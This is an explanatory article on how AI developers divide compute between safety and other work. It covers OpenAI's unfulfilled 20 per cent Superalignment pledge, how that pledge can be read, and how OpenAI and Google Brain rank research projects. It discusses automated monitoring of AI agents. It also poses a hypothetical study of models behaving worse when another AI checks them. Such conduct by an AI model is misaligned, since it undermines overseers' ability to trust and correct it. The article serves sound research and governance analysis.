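# How AI companies divide computing power between planned safety work and exploratory safety research

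## What the compute is used for and why safety teams compete for it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop artificial intelligence on large numbers of specialised chips, many of them graphics processing units (GPUs). The processing capacity of these chips is called compute. Companies use it to train new models, run finished ones for customers and do research. Some of that research is on safety, which involves finding out whether a model could cause harm and training it to behave as its developers intend. Safety teams use the same chips as the company's other teams. Each company decides in its internal budget how much compute they get, and outsiders know little beyond what the companies disclose and what journalists and analysts can work out.

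Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure from January to June 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion it spent in the same months of 2025. These figures come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*, which drew on the company's IPO prospectus. Compute is Anthropic's biggest expense. The company runs it as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides what each workload gets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

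### GPU-hours and H100-equivalents

Compute is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's use of compute, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, a model released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. That is about 86 million to 396 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, which Epoch AI gives as the general price, the training would cost about $170 million to $790 million.

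Chips differ in speed, so some do more computation in an hour than others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a common conversion, which divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip is specified to perform per second by the H100's figure, 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion, counts as 0.66 of an H100, and Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as 2.53. A thousand Trainium2 chips running for an hour therefore supply about 660 H100-equivalent hours. The conversion is rough because specification sheets give peak speed, and real jobs run below it, some far below.

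Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the largest developers' computing power at the end of 2025: 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. The error ranges are wide enough that Google DeepMind may well have had more than OpenAI.

### Where a company's compute goes

Estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that the split of compute between serving customers and research and development (R&D) can change a lot in a year. Serving customers means running a finished model to answer their requests, which engineers call inference. Tom's Hardware calculates that inference took at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44 per cent a year before. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's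 own use of Claude. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI shifted towards inference, from about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024 to roughly equal amounts in 2025.

The best-known use of R&D compute is the final training run, the months-long computation that produces the model a company releases, but it accounts for a small part of the spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong. For each company, they estimated the cost of training its released models and divided it by total R&D compute spending.

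| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, tests of ideas, and models that the companies never released. Denain and Wu's explanation is that a company at the frontier faces many plausible research directions and has to spend heavily to learn which of them work at scale. A company further behind can skip some of this search by reading papers, hearing rumours or training on a leader's outputs.

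The evidence for that explanation is thin, as Denain and Wu acknowledge. MiniMax fits it, but Z.ai does not. Even MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12 per cent, though that is a lower bound because the total still includes the research behind them. OpenAI's figure is also uncertain because it comes from investor documents that journalists saw in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection. The finding that final runs are the smaller part looks much better supported than any explanation of why the companies differ.

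A safety team therefore competes for R&D compute mainly with capability experiments, which researchers run to try to make models more capable. These experiments come in all sizes, and researchers always have more of them to run. Epoch AI's breakdown doesn't list safety separately, so the about 90 per cent of OpenAI's R&D spending that went to other things includes whatever its safety teams used.

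Evaluations also use some of the compute. Staff test a finished or unfinished model on tasks that measure its abilities and behavior, and they repeat the tests when the model changes.

Compute is also used to monitor AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. Anthropic's researchers and engineers now hand much of their work to agents, and automated monitors check what the agents do. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), one Anthropic analysis covered more than 30,000 agents running at once and over a billion decisions, of which the monitors blocked about one in 47,000. Monitoring earns no revenue and trains no model, and the need for it grows with the number of agents. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for public disclosure of compute use, puts monitoring in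 its own category, separate from R&D, inference for customers and inference for internal use.

Denain and Wu point out that research jobs keep chips less busy than final training runs do, because experiments involve waiting between runs, failed jobs and debugging. The company still pays for those hours, so a team's share of spending can overstate its share of the computation the chips performed.

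### What different kinds of safety work need

Safety research is not one kind of job, and its demands on the chips vary enormously.

Fine-tuning studies are among the safety experiments that need the least compute. Researchers train an existing model a little further on a small set of examples and look at how its behaviour changes. With a small model, this takes few chips and little time, so they can run it again the next day if the result is puzzling.

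Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. On a small model, this can also take little compute. On a large one, they need enough chips at once to hold the model in memory, and they have to run it over a lot of text while recording its internal states. They may then train other networks to interpret the recordings. A team with a decent monthly total of GPU-hours can still be unable to do this work if the hours come in blocks too small to run the model.

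Alignment training changes the behaviour of the model a company plans to release, so the compute it needs rises with the size of that model. Much of it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts at a task and training strengthens the ones that score well. Producing the attempts is inference, and Denain and Wu assume that chips do far less useful arithmetic per hour in this phase than in earlier stages of training. People disagree about whether alignment training should count as safety compute, since it also tends to improve the product.

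Agent evaluations use a lot of compute because they have to be repeated. An agent may work for hours on one task and succeed on one attempt but not the next, so a single run is weak evidence of what it can do. If a team runs 200 tasks ten times each on five versions of a model, that is 10,000 runs, and each additional version adds 2,000.

Public figures for the cost of such work are scarce. In one project, nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended safety research problem for 800 cumulative hours and used roughly $18,000 of compute, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At $2 an hour for an H100, that money would buy 9,000 GPU-hours, which a fleet the size of Anthropic's at the end of 2025 uses in about half a minute. The project's cost can't be generalized to other safety research, such as interpretability on a frontier model or a full round of agent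 evaluations.

Anthropic has begun to publish how it allocates compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training very large models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). That is plausible, and it means that a small safety share is not by itself proof of neglect. But it doesn't show that the share is big enough, because a company that gives its safety teams little compute will mostly see safety projects that need little.

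### Opportunity cost

Safety teams have to compete for compute, even though $18,000 can pay for a research project, partly because companies can't quickly get more of it. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic links its results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and that when demand exceeds that capacity, it buys short-term compute, which typically costs more per unit. Others also want the same chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes tight supply and a rise of about 30 per cent in the price of a GPU-hour during 2026.

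Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending is growing fourfold each year. Yet Anthropic states in its prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". Its total compute is therefore close to fixed within any one quarter, so giving one team more leaves less for the others.

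The opportunity cost of compute, meaning the value of its best alternative use, can be far higher than the rental bill. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion of revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, or almost $7 of revenue per dollar spent. When customers are waiting, a safety project that uses $1 million worth of compute might in principle displace nearly $7 million of sales. That probably overstates the loss, because the ratio is an average and the waiting customers may be worth less than those already served. More often, the project displaces another experiment, whose value nobody knows in advance.

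Using a chip that would otherwise sit idle takes almost nothing away from other projects, as long as the job running on it can stop at once when more urgent work needs the chip. Engineers call such a job preemptible. Many small studies can run this way, but a long agent evaluation that must finish before a release date can't safely depend on idle chips.

### Two distinctions

Safety work varies in how far it can be planned. Priority work, such as the tests a company means to finish before releasing a model, has a named goal and usually a deadline. Exploratory research starts without a fixed deliverable because its result might change what the goals should be.

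A team can get compute from a reserved allocation or a flexible pool. A reserved allocation is compute that the company has promised to a team or purpose in advance. A flexible pool is compute that the budget leaves unassigned and that managers grant on request between planning rounds.

It is natural to assume that priority work runs on reserved compute and exploration lives off the pool. Often it may, but nothing forces it. Imagine a company whose safety teams have 100 units of compute for one quarter, the period for which OpenAI has set such budgets. The planners reserve 60 units and leave 40 in the pool. By the end of the quarter the teams have used them like this:

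| | Priority work | Exploratory research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved allocation | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Flexible pool | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The 45 units went to pre-release tests that were scheduled from the start. An interpretability group had 15 reserved units to use on whatever looked promising. Then a revised version of the model arrived late in the quarter and needed a second, unplanned round of tests, which took 25 units from the pool. The last 15 went to a researcher who had seen a model behave oddly and wanted to know why.

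Now suppose that customer demand jumps in the first week and the company takes 30 of the pool's 40 units to meet it. Even if managers give the remaining ten to the second round of tests, it is 15 units short, and the company must delay the release, test less or find the compute elsewhere. The interpretability group has no deadline, but it keeps its 15 units because the company promised them. The company made no such promise for the tests, despite their importance.

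Reserving compute has a downside too. If the interpretability group has no good idea that quarter, its 15 units go into weak experiments or sit idle while the tests wait, unless someone has the authority to move them. A company could also reserve all 60 units for named goals and truthfully announce a guaranteed safety budget, while exploratory research has to request compute from the pool. Outsiders could not detect this from the total, which would still be 100.

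A promise of compute also needs to specify a unit, because a fixed number of chips becomes a smaller share of a growing fleet. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. A team with a fixed reservation of 100,000 would have seen its share fall from 26 per cent to less than 6 per cent. Reserving a percentage avoids this if the percentage applies to the fleet as it grows, rather than to the fleet on the day of the promise. The company also needs to specify whether the percentage is of all its compute or only its R&D compute.

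## OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent for safety

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known public promise of compute for safety research. It set up the Superalignment team to work out how people could control superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged to give this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It disbanded the team ten months later. People familiar with the team's work told journalists that it never had close to 20% of the company's compute. OpenAI has since given its own account of what the promise covered.

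### The pledge

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good as a human at this kind of research. They would then test whether they could trust it and run it on "vast amounts of compute". They expected their priorities to change substantially as they learned more, so OpenAI was promising compute mostly for exploratory research.

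The plan implied that the team would need far more chips later than at the start. Until the automated researcher existed, a small group of people would run experiments on existing models. After that, the team could use as many chips as the company would give it. OpenAI published no schedule for allocating the compute.

The wording also left unclear who would get the compute. At the top of the announcement, OpenAI introduced the team and the 20 per cent in one sentence, as resources for "this effort". Further down, it dedicated the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. It presented the team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT.

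Journalists described the amount differently. The Decoder, an AI news site, wrote of 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The South China Morning Post said in a headline that the mission would use a fifth of OpenAI's compute, which most readers would take to mean a fifth of whatever the company had at any time. Leike used the same shorthand on Twitter, writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

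### A quarterly budget and refused requests

The first detailed account of what the team received was a Fortune magazine article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), which drew on half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They described a compute budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Between reassessments, researchers with a new project could ask for "flex" compute, which was GPU capacity beyond that budget. The quarterly budget was a reserved allocation that lasted only three months, and flex was a flexible pool.

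The Superalignment team's quarterly budget was far below 20 per cent, and executives routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and other executives, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

The pledge seems to have played no part in how OpenAI allocated chips. If the company had written it into its budget, a team using a small part of its share would not have needed to ask for flex. One source told Kahn that nobody had set clear metrics for calculating the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

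In December 2023 the team did publish experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one. Kahn's source said that the lack of compute held back more ambitious ideas. Kahn doesn't describe those ideas, so outsiders can't judge what the team could have done with the missing compute.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortages began. In November 2023, Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five sources said that the team's access to compute got worse after this, because Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its allocation. Another said that the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

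Both accounts can be true, since the team could have been short of compute from the start and had even less once its advocate was gone. But a decline that began in November would suggest that the team's compute depended on one man's standing with his colleagues, while a shortage from the start would suggest that even a cofounder with a board seat could not get the company to deliver what it had promised.

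Leike made the complaint under his own name when he resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and had sometimes struggled for compute. The timing he gave fits the five sources' account better, although he wasn't describing the team's whole history. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him and described their own approach to safety, which included a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing. Kahn interpreted this as a shift away from theoretical work on future models and towards testing models under development. Such tests are mostly priority work, so the shift favoured safety research that the team had not been set up to do.

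### One to two per cent

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in The New Yorker. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told them that it had between 1 and 2 per cent of OpenAI's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the company's oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, but OpenAI disputes this. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarised the investigation the same day, and Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on it, *OpenAI #16*, quotes the passage on the team at length.

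The age of the chips affects what the percentage means. If the four people were counting chips, and the team's chips were half as fast as the company's average, 2 per cent of the chips would have supplied about 1 per cent of the processing capacity.

According to the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike told Farrow and Marantz that the commitment was nonetheless "a pretty effective retention tool".

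The two investigations agree, but they are not fully independent. Both rely largely on unnamed people close to a team of about 25, so some of the sources may be the same. Some may also have been bitter about how the team ended. On the other hand, Kahn's sources took a risk by talking, because former employees had signed exit agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested equity if they criticised the company. Some of the sources gave this as their reason for staying anonymous. The claim that the team got far less than a fifth looks well supported. The range of 1 to 2 per cent is less certain, because nobody has explained how the four people arrived at it.

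### OpenAI's later account

In the summer of 2024, US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety research. OpenAI replied that it had committed at least 20 per cent of its secured resources to AI safety over multiple years. It said it was still upholding the commitment, which was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* (2024) quotes a post on X from 1 August in which Altman made the same point. The article itself gives the figure as "up to 20%", although Altman described 20 per cent as a minimum.

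OpenAI's 2023 announcement gives this account some support, since it said the company expected many teams to contribute. But by 2024 the purpose had widened from superintelligence alignment to AI safety in general. In 2023, OpenAI had treated the safety of its current products as separate, existing work. Under the 2024 wording, it could count compute that it was already using to make ChatGPT safer. The total from which the 20 per cent would come also differed, even between two statements made within days of each other. In its letter to the senators, OpenAI referred to resources it "had secured", while Altman wrote only of "the computing resources".

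A trial in 2026 did little to clear this up. Elon Musk, another of OpenAI's founders, had sued the company for abandoning its charitable mission. The judge told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Sutskever testified that the Superalignment team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term".

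Rosie Campbell, who had worked on a different safety team, agreed under cross-examination that OpenAI needed computing power for commercial products but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site, reports no testimony from her on the 20 per cent. Her recollection that OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team at the end of 2024 conflicts with Kahn's article, which appeared in May of that year, just after OpenAI had done so. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026).

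OpenAI's more recent safety commitments do not specify a share of compute. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company promised to keep investing "aggressively" in alignment research. It was then moving research jobs to more secure computing environments and gave priority to safety and alignment jobs. This helps safety teams resume work sooner but does not determine the size of their compute budget. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and safeguards that developers must have in place before they pass each capability threshold.

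The same month, OpenAI disclosed in its second *Research acceleration* report (2026) that researchers' documented work on safety and alignment, measured in weeks, rose by 77 per cent between January and September. This is a sign of more effort, but it measures people's time, not compute. If the compute for that work had stayed the same, the amount available per week of work would have fallen by over 40 per cent.

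### A fixed amount in a growing fleet

Readers could understand the pledge to mean amounts of compute that differ by a factor of 40. Let C be the compute that OpenAI would use by running its July 2023 stock for one year. Suppose that its total use then triples every year. Epoch AI reports that the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres grew at that rate in 2024 and 2025, but extending the rate to mid-2027 is an assumption. Over the four years of the pledge, the company would use C + 3C + 9C + 27C = 40C.

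| Year | OpenAI's total | 0.2C spread evenly over four years | 0.2C every year | A fifth of each year's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 0.05C (5%) | 0.2C (20%) | 0.2C (20%) |
| 2 | 3C | 0.05C (1.7%) | 0.2C (6.7%) | 0.6C (20%) |
| 3 | 9C | 0.05C (0.6%) | 0.2C (2.2%) | 1.8C (20%) |
| 4 | 27C | 0.05C (0.2%) | 0.2C (0.7%) | 5.4C (20%) |
| All four | 40C | 0.2C (0.5%) | 0.8C (2%) | 8C (20%) |

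On the narrowest reading, OpenAI promised safety research a fifth of one year's use of its 2023 chips, or half a per cent of all the computing power it would use over the four years. If it gave the researchers a fifth of those chips for all four years, the share would be 2 per cent. The share reaches 20 per cent only if the promise also covers computing power acquired later, which the words "secured to date" exclude.

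Saving most of the compute for the fourth year would have made little difference. If the company had provided 2 per cent of C in each of the first three years, it would still have owed 14 per cent of C in the fourth, which is about half a per cent of that year's total compute.

Tripling probably understates the dilution, because newer chips do more computation for the same electricity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. At that rate the four-year total is 85C, and the two smaller readings come to about 0.2 and 0.9 per cent. Much of the dilution has already happened. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had around 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. A fifth of that, 20,000, was about 5 per cent of the fleet a year later and just over 1 per cent by the end of 2025.

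Farrow and Marantz describe the pledge as potentially worth more than a billion dollars, which hints at how OpenAI's staff understood it. At $2 per GPU-hour, running 20,000 H100-equivalents costs about $350 million a year, or $1.4 billion over four years. Their figure therefore fits the middle reading, a fifth of the 2023 chips for the whole period. This is weak evidence, because GPU prices change and the company may have had fewer chips in July than in December.

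On the middle reading, OpenAI broke its promise. It had to provide 20 per cent of its compute at the start and nearly 7 per cent once its fleet had tripled, but the team reportedly had 1 or 2 per cent. On the smallest reading, a team with 1 to 2 per cent in the spring of 2024 could have been roughly on schedule, because an even 5 per cent of the 2023 stock is 1.7 per cent of a stock three times as large. Nobody can show a breach of that version before the four years end in July 2027. It gives the team almost no protection, because OpenAI can keep it while providing so little compute.

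### What a guarantee has to specify

The amount of compute promised depends mainly on the base, the quantity from which the company takes its percentage. Tying the base to the compute used in each period would have prevented the dilution. It also matters whether the base is all compute or only R&D compute. OpenAI split its compute roughly equally between R&D and other uses in 2025, so a fifth of its R&D compute was about a tenth of the total. Measuring the percentage in H100-equivalent hours would have stopped OpenAI from meeting its promise with its oldest cluster, at least in theory. "Secured" is also imprecise, since a company can secure chips by contract long before they arrive.

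A promise of compute needs to cover the same period as the budget used to allocate it. OpenAI made its promise for four years but allocated compute by the quarter, so an executive could refuse a request in any one quarter without breaking the promise. A quarterly minimum would have given the safety team a specific commitment to cite when it asked for compute.

Who receives the compute matters more now than in 2023, because some kinds of safety work have come to use very large amounts of it. In its August 2026 post, OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference being monitored. This figure is separate from the 20 per cent in the pledge, but under the company-wide wording of 2024, OpenAI could plausibly count monitoring towards the pledge. In the fourth year of the example, the company uses 27C. If it monitors inference that amounts to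 1C, less than 4 per cent of the year's total, the monitoring uses 0.2C. That alone would satisfy the smallest reading of the pledge, without any research on superintelligence. To satisfy the middle reading, the company would have to monitor 4C of inference, about 15 per cent of that year's compute. Monitoring may well be a good use of compute, but a company that counts it towards a research guarantee can meet the guarantee without giving its researchers any.

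A guarantee of compute also has to limit who can refuse requests for it. According to Kahn, the executives who turned down the team's requests were responsible for all of the company's research and technology, so they were weighing safety experiments against everything else they had to deliver. Some ranking of this kind is unavoidable when compute is short, but it shouldn't apply to compute the company has already promised. An executive who wants to take that compute back should need the agreement of someone without a competing project, and should have to record the reason.

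The nonprofit that oversees OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, which governs safety and security practices across the company, according to the OpenAI Foundation. In principle, the committee could ask for records of computing use each quarter and compare them with the 20 per cent promise.

Outside assessors are less suited to checking the promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, introduced four organisations that will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the list of things OpenAI may show them, which includes unfinished models, source code and training data but not compute budgets.

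The assessors also face limits on what they can publish. One of them, Apollo Research, says OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can report what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Under such rules, an assessor could not have published what Kahn's sources told him on their word alone.

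With these terms settled, OpenAI might have promised that each quarter, 5 per cent of all H100-equivalent hours used for R&D would go to research on superintelligence alignment, excluding tests and monitoring of current products. Only the Safety and Security Committee could approve an exception, and it would publish the result once a year. The 5 per cent is only an example, but even that share would give researchers more than three times as much compute in the final year of the pledge as 20 per cent of the 2023 chips, if R&D used half of all compute. A mandatory minimum share, which some people have proposed for the whole industry, would need the same terms.

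### Whether a guaranteed share wastes chips

The best argument against such a promise is that a safety team may not have enough good uses for the compute. The Superalignment team had about 25 members when OpenAI disbanded it. A fifth of OpenAI's end-of-2023 fleet would have given each of them 800 H100-equivalents around the clock, worth about $38,000 a day at $2 an hour each. Designing enough worthwhile experiments to use that much compute is hard. Murati may have meant something like this when she called the commitment unrealistic, though she may equally have meant that the company could not spare the chips.

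The evidence from OpenAI doesn't show that the safety team had more compute than it could use. Such a team would have no reason to keep asking for more, and this one kept asking while it was far below its promised share. The refused requests show that the shortage began well before waste would have become a problem, though they don't prove that the experiments were good. If OpenAI was worried about waste, it could have granted a few requests and looked at the results.

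The amount of computing power that researchers can use has also risen. According to OpenAI's November report, the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices in October 2026, and the 90th percentile was $23,000. That is more than half of what the 2023 pledge would have been per person, although list prices may be well above what the computation costs OpenAI.

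The same report contains better support for the critics. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute. The question was hypothetical and the survey wasn't specific to safety staff, but the answer suggests that a team with a fixed amount of compute for experiments might gladly trade some of it for something else, and a guarantee should allow that.

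The company can deal with idle chips fairly well by lending the team's unused ones to other projects for preemptible jobs. The team keeps its right to the compute even in weeks when it has no work for it, so nobody has to invent experiments to use up a quota. The company still loses some efficiency, because it can't put a long training run on chips it may have to return the same day.

Lending compute works less well over several years. If the team gives up 0.2C in the first year and gets the same number of chip-hours back in the fourth, it lends a fifth of the company's compute and gets back less than 1 per cent of what the company has by then. This hardly matters for small experiments, which need the same number of chip-hours in either year. But the company's newest models tend to grow with its fleet, so the team can do much less work on them with the hours it gets back.

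The Superalignment plan depended on this kind of delay, because most of the compute was meant for an automated researcher that did not exist yet. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher, which the company says could also do alignment research. The pledge's four years end in July 2027, eight months before that target.

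## How OpenAI and Google rank research projects for compute

Every large AI company turns down research projects, as OpenAI did when it refused the Superalignment team extra compute. According to Fortune (2026), the established companies often complain that they can't do open-ended research, train their latest models and serve customers all at once.

At OpenAI, senior managers rank projects and give large blocks of compute to a few of them. Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, instead gave every researcher an equal share to use as they liked. People who worked under these systems have described them in interviews, but none said how much compute safety teams got. We can therefore only infer from the rules how a safety project would fare.

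### Central ranking at OpenAI

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, runs the company's research with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. In the interview *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026), Chen said that the high-level roadmap should stay stable so that people have something constant to rely on, but that the order of the work and the resources for each part can change. Allocating compute is one time when such changes happen, because managers have to ask whether chips and people are going to the highest priorities.

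The interviewer had heard that OpenAI goes through about 300 research projects every one to two months. Chen neither confirmed nor corrected this. He said the company was focusing its bets and that its compute allocation was becoming a little more "directive", meaning that leadership prescribes more of it.

Chen named three main areas of research. Pre-training gives a model broad knowledge, reinforcement learning teaches it to reason, and "alignment and post-training" covers later work on its behaviour. Each research organisation puts roughly three to five bets into the main roadmap, and these get the large blocks of compute. Managers also receive flexible pools to spend on projects they believe in or to adjust the prescribed allocations. If there is one organisation for each area, that makes nine to 15 bets, compared with about 300 projects. Many of the 300 may be parts of a bet, and the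 others depend on what managers have left in their pools.

Researchers can get a project onto the roadmap by bringing what Chen called "cold hard evidence". He said some core parts of the roadmap began this way, with a researcher's idea that no manager had been promoting. Managers can also push ideas themselves, and staff tend to listen because many managers earned their position by doing the best research.

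OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, needed that kind of push. The existing training methods were working well, and people asked why the company should do anything else. Chen credits Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, among others, with believing in the idea early. Even with their support, getting the whole company behind it took a lot of effort.

Chen didn't say how long a grant of compute lasts or how OpenAI takes chips back. If the reviews come every one to two months, a project presumably keeps its chips until the next one. That is shorter than the quarterly cycle that Fortune (2024) reported for the Superalignment team's budget. OpenAI does reuse freed chips quickly. In August 2026, it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Within a week, about 85 per cent of the GPUs this freed in the reinforcement learning jobs OpenAI analysed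 were in use for other models.

OpenAI also ranks its products. Machine Heart's *What Is OpenAI Racing to Achieve Under Compute Constraints?* summarises a 2026 interview in which Greg Brockman, the company's president, described how a hard limit on compute forced it to rank them harshly. The two top priorities were a personal assistant and an agent that solves difficult problems at work, and OpenAI didn't have enough compute for both. It had already moved compute away from Sora, its video generator. This account is second-hand, but it suggests that even a product in public use could lose compute to something ranked higher. Safety isn't one of the two priorities, but that may mean little because both are products.

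### Credits at Google Brain

Noam Shazeer co-invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and worked at Google Brain for years. In early 2025, Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*. Shazeer compared Brain's way of allocating chips to a universal basic income, in which basically everyone had one credit and people could pool them.

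By Shazeer's account, a researcher could try any idea that fit within one credit without proposing it to anyone or showing evidence that it would work. For a bigger experiment, the researcher needed colleagues to give up some of their own computing. Shazeer didn't say how many chips a credit covered or how long it lasted.

Pooling credits gets difficult as experiments grow. If 500 researchers share 10,000 chips and each has one credit, a credit is worth 20 chips. A job that needs 2,000 chips takes 100 credits, so the person who wants to run it has to persuade 99 colleagues to stop their own experiments until it finishes.

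Shazeer liked that the credits encouraged people to abandon ideas that weren't working. A researcher who gave up on an idea still had the credit to spend on another one.

Google has allocated the compute for Gemini, its current family of models, mostly from the top. Shazeer said this had led to much more collaboration and fewer cases of five groups building the same thing. But it also gives people a reason to oversell their work. The person in charge hears from hundreds of groups, all of which report that things are going well and that they should have more chips. Shazeer expected Google to combine the two approaches in future. He and Dean did not mention safety teams in this part of the conversation.

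### The same safety project under both systems

A researcher might suspect that AI models behave worse when they expect another AI, rather than a person, to check their work. She thinks there is a one in ten chance that she is right, and the answer would not improve any product. Her first test, on a small model, would use 20 chips for two weeks and cost about $13,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. If the result is interesting, she would need 2,000 chips for a month to test a model of the size the company sells, at a cost of about $2.9 million.

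The table applies the two systems to her project, on the assumption that OpenAI holds reviews every one to two months and that a Brain credit is worth 20 chips.

| | Central ranking | Credits |
|---|---|---|
| Who must agree to the small study | Her manager, who has a flexible pool | Nobody |
| Who must agree to the large study | The research leadership | 99 colleagues |
| Evidence she needs | Enough to compete with other bets | None for the small study, enough to win over colleagues for the large one |
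| How long she keeps the chips | Probably until the next review | As long as she likes for her own 20; as long as colleagues agree for the rest |
| How she loses them | Another project ranks higher | Colleagues take their credits back |

Under central ranking, her first problem is that she needs compute to produce the result that would get her compute. The manager's pool can solve this, since 20 chips is a small request. But the manager also has to deliver three to five bets that the leadership cares about, and any bet that falls behind will need chips from the pool, so even a manager who likes her idea may give the chips to a late bet instead.

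If the small study produces a striking result, central ranking works very well for the researcher, because the leadership can give her 2,000 chips in one decision and she doesn't have to collect credits from 99 people. An unclear result is more likely, though, because small models may not be capable enough to behave in the way she suspects. She then has no hard evidence and needs a senior person to believe in the idea anyway, as Pachocki and Sutskever did with reasoning.

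With credits, she can start on the day she has the idea and continue for months if the first results are confusing, which is valuable for exploratory research. She will probably never run the large study, because most of her colleagues have their own experiments to finish and she can offer them only a one in ten chance of a finding that helps no product.

Some safety projects would do far better under central ranking than others. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how confident companies are in their monitoring of models. If he is right, better monitoring would let the rest of the company's research move faster, and a manager could defend it for that reason alone. Tests that the company must finish before a release are similarly easy to defend. A project that might only show that people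 have been worrying about the wrong problem is much harder to defend.

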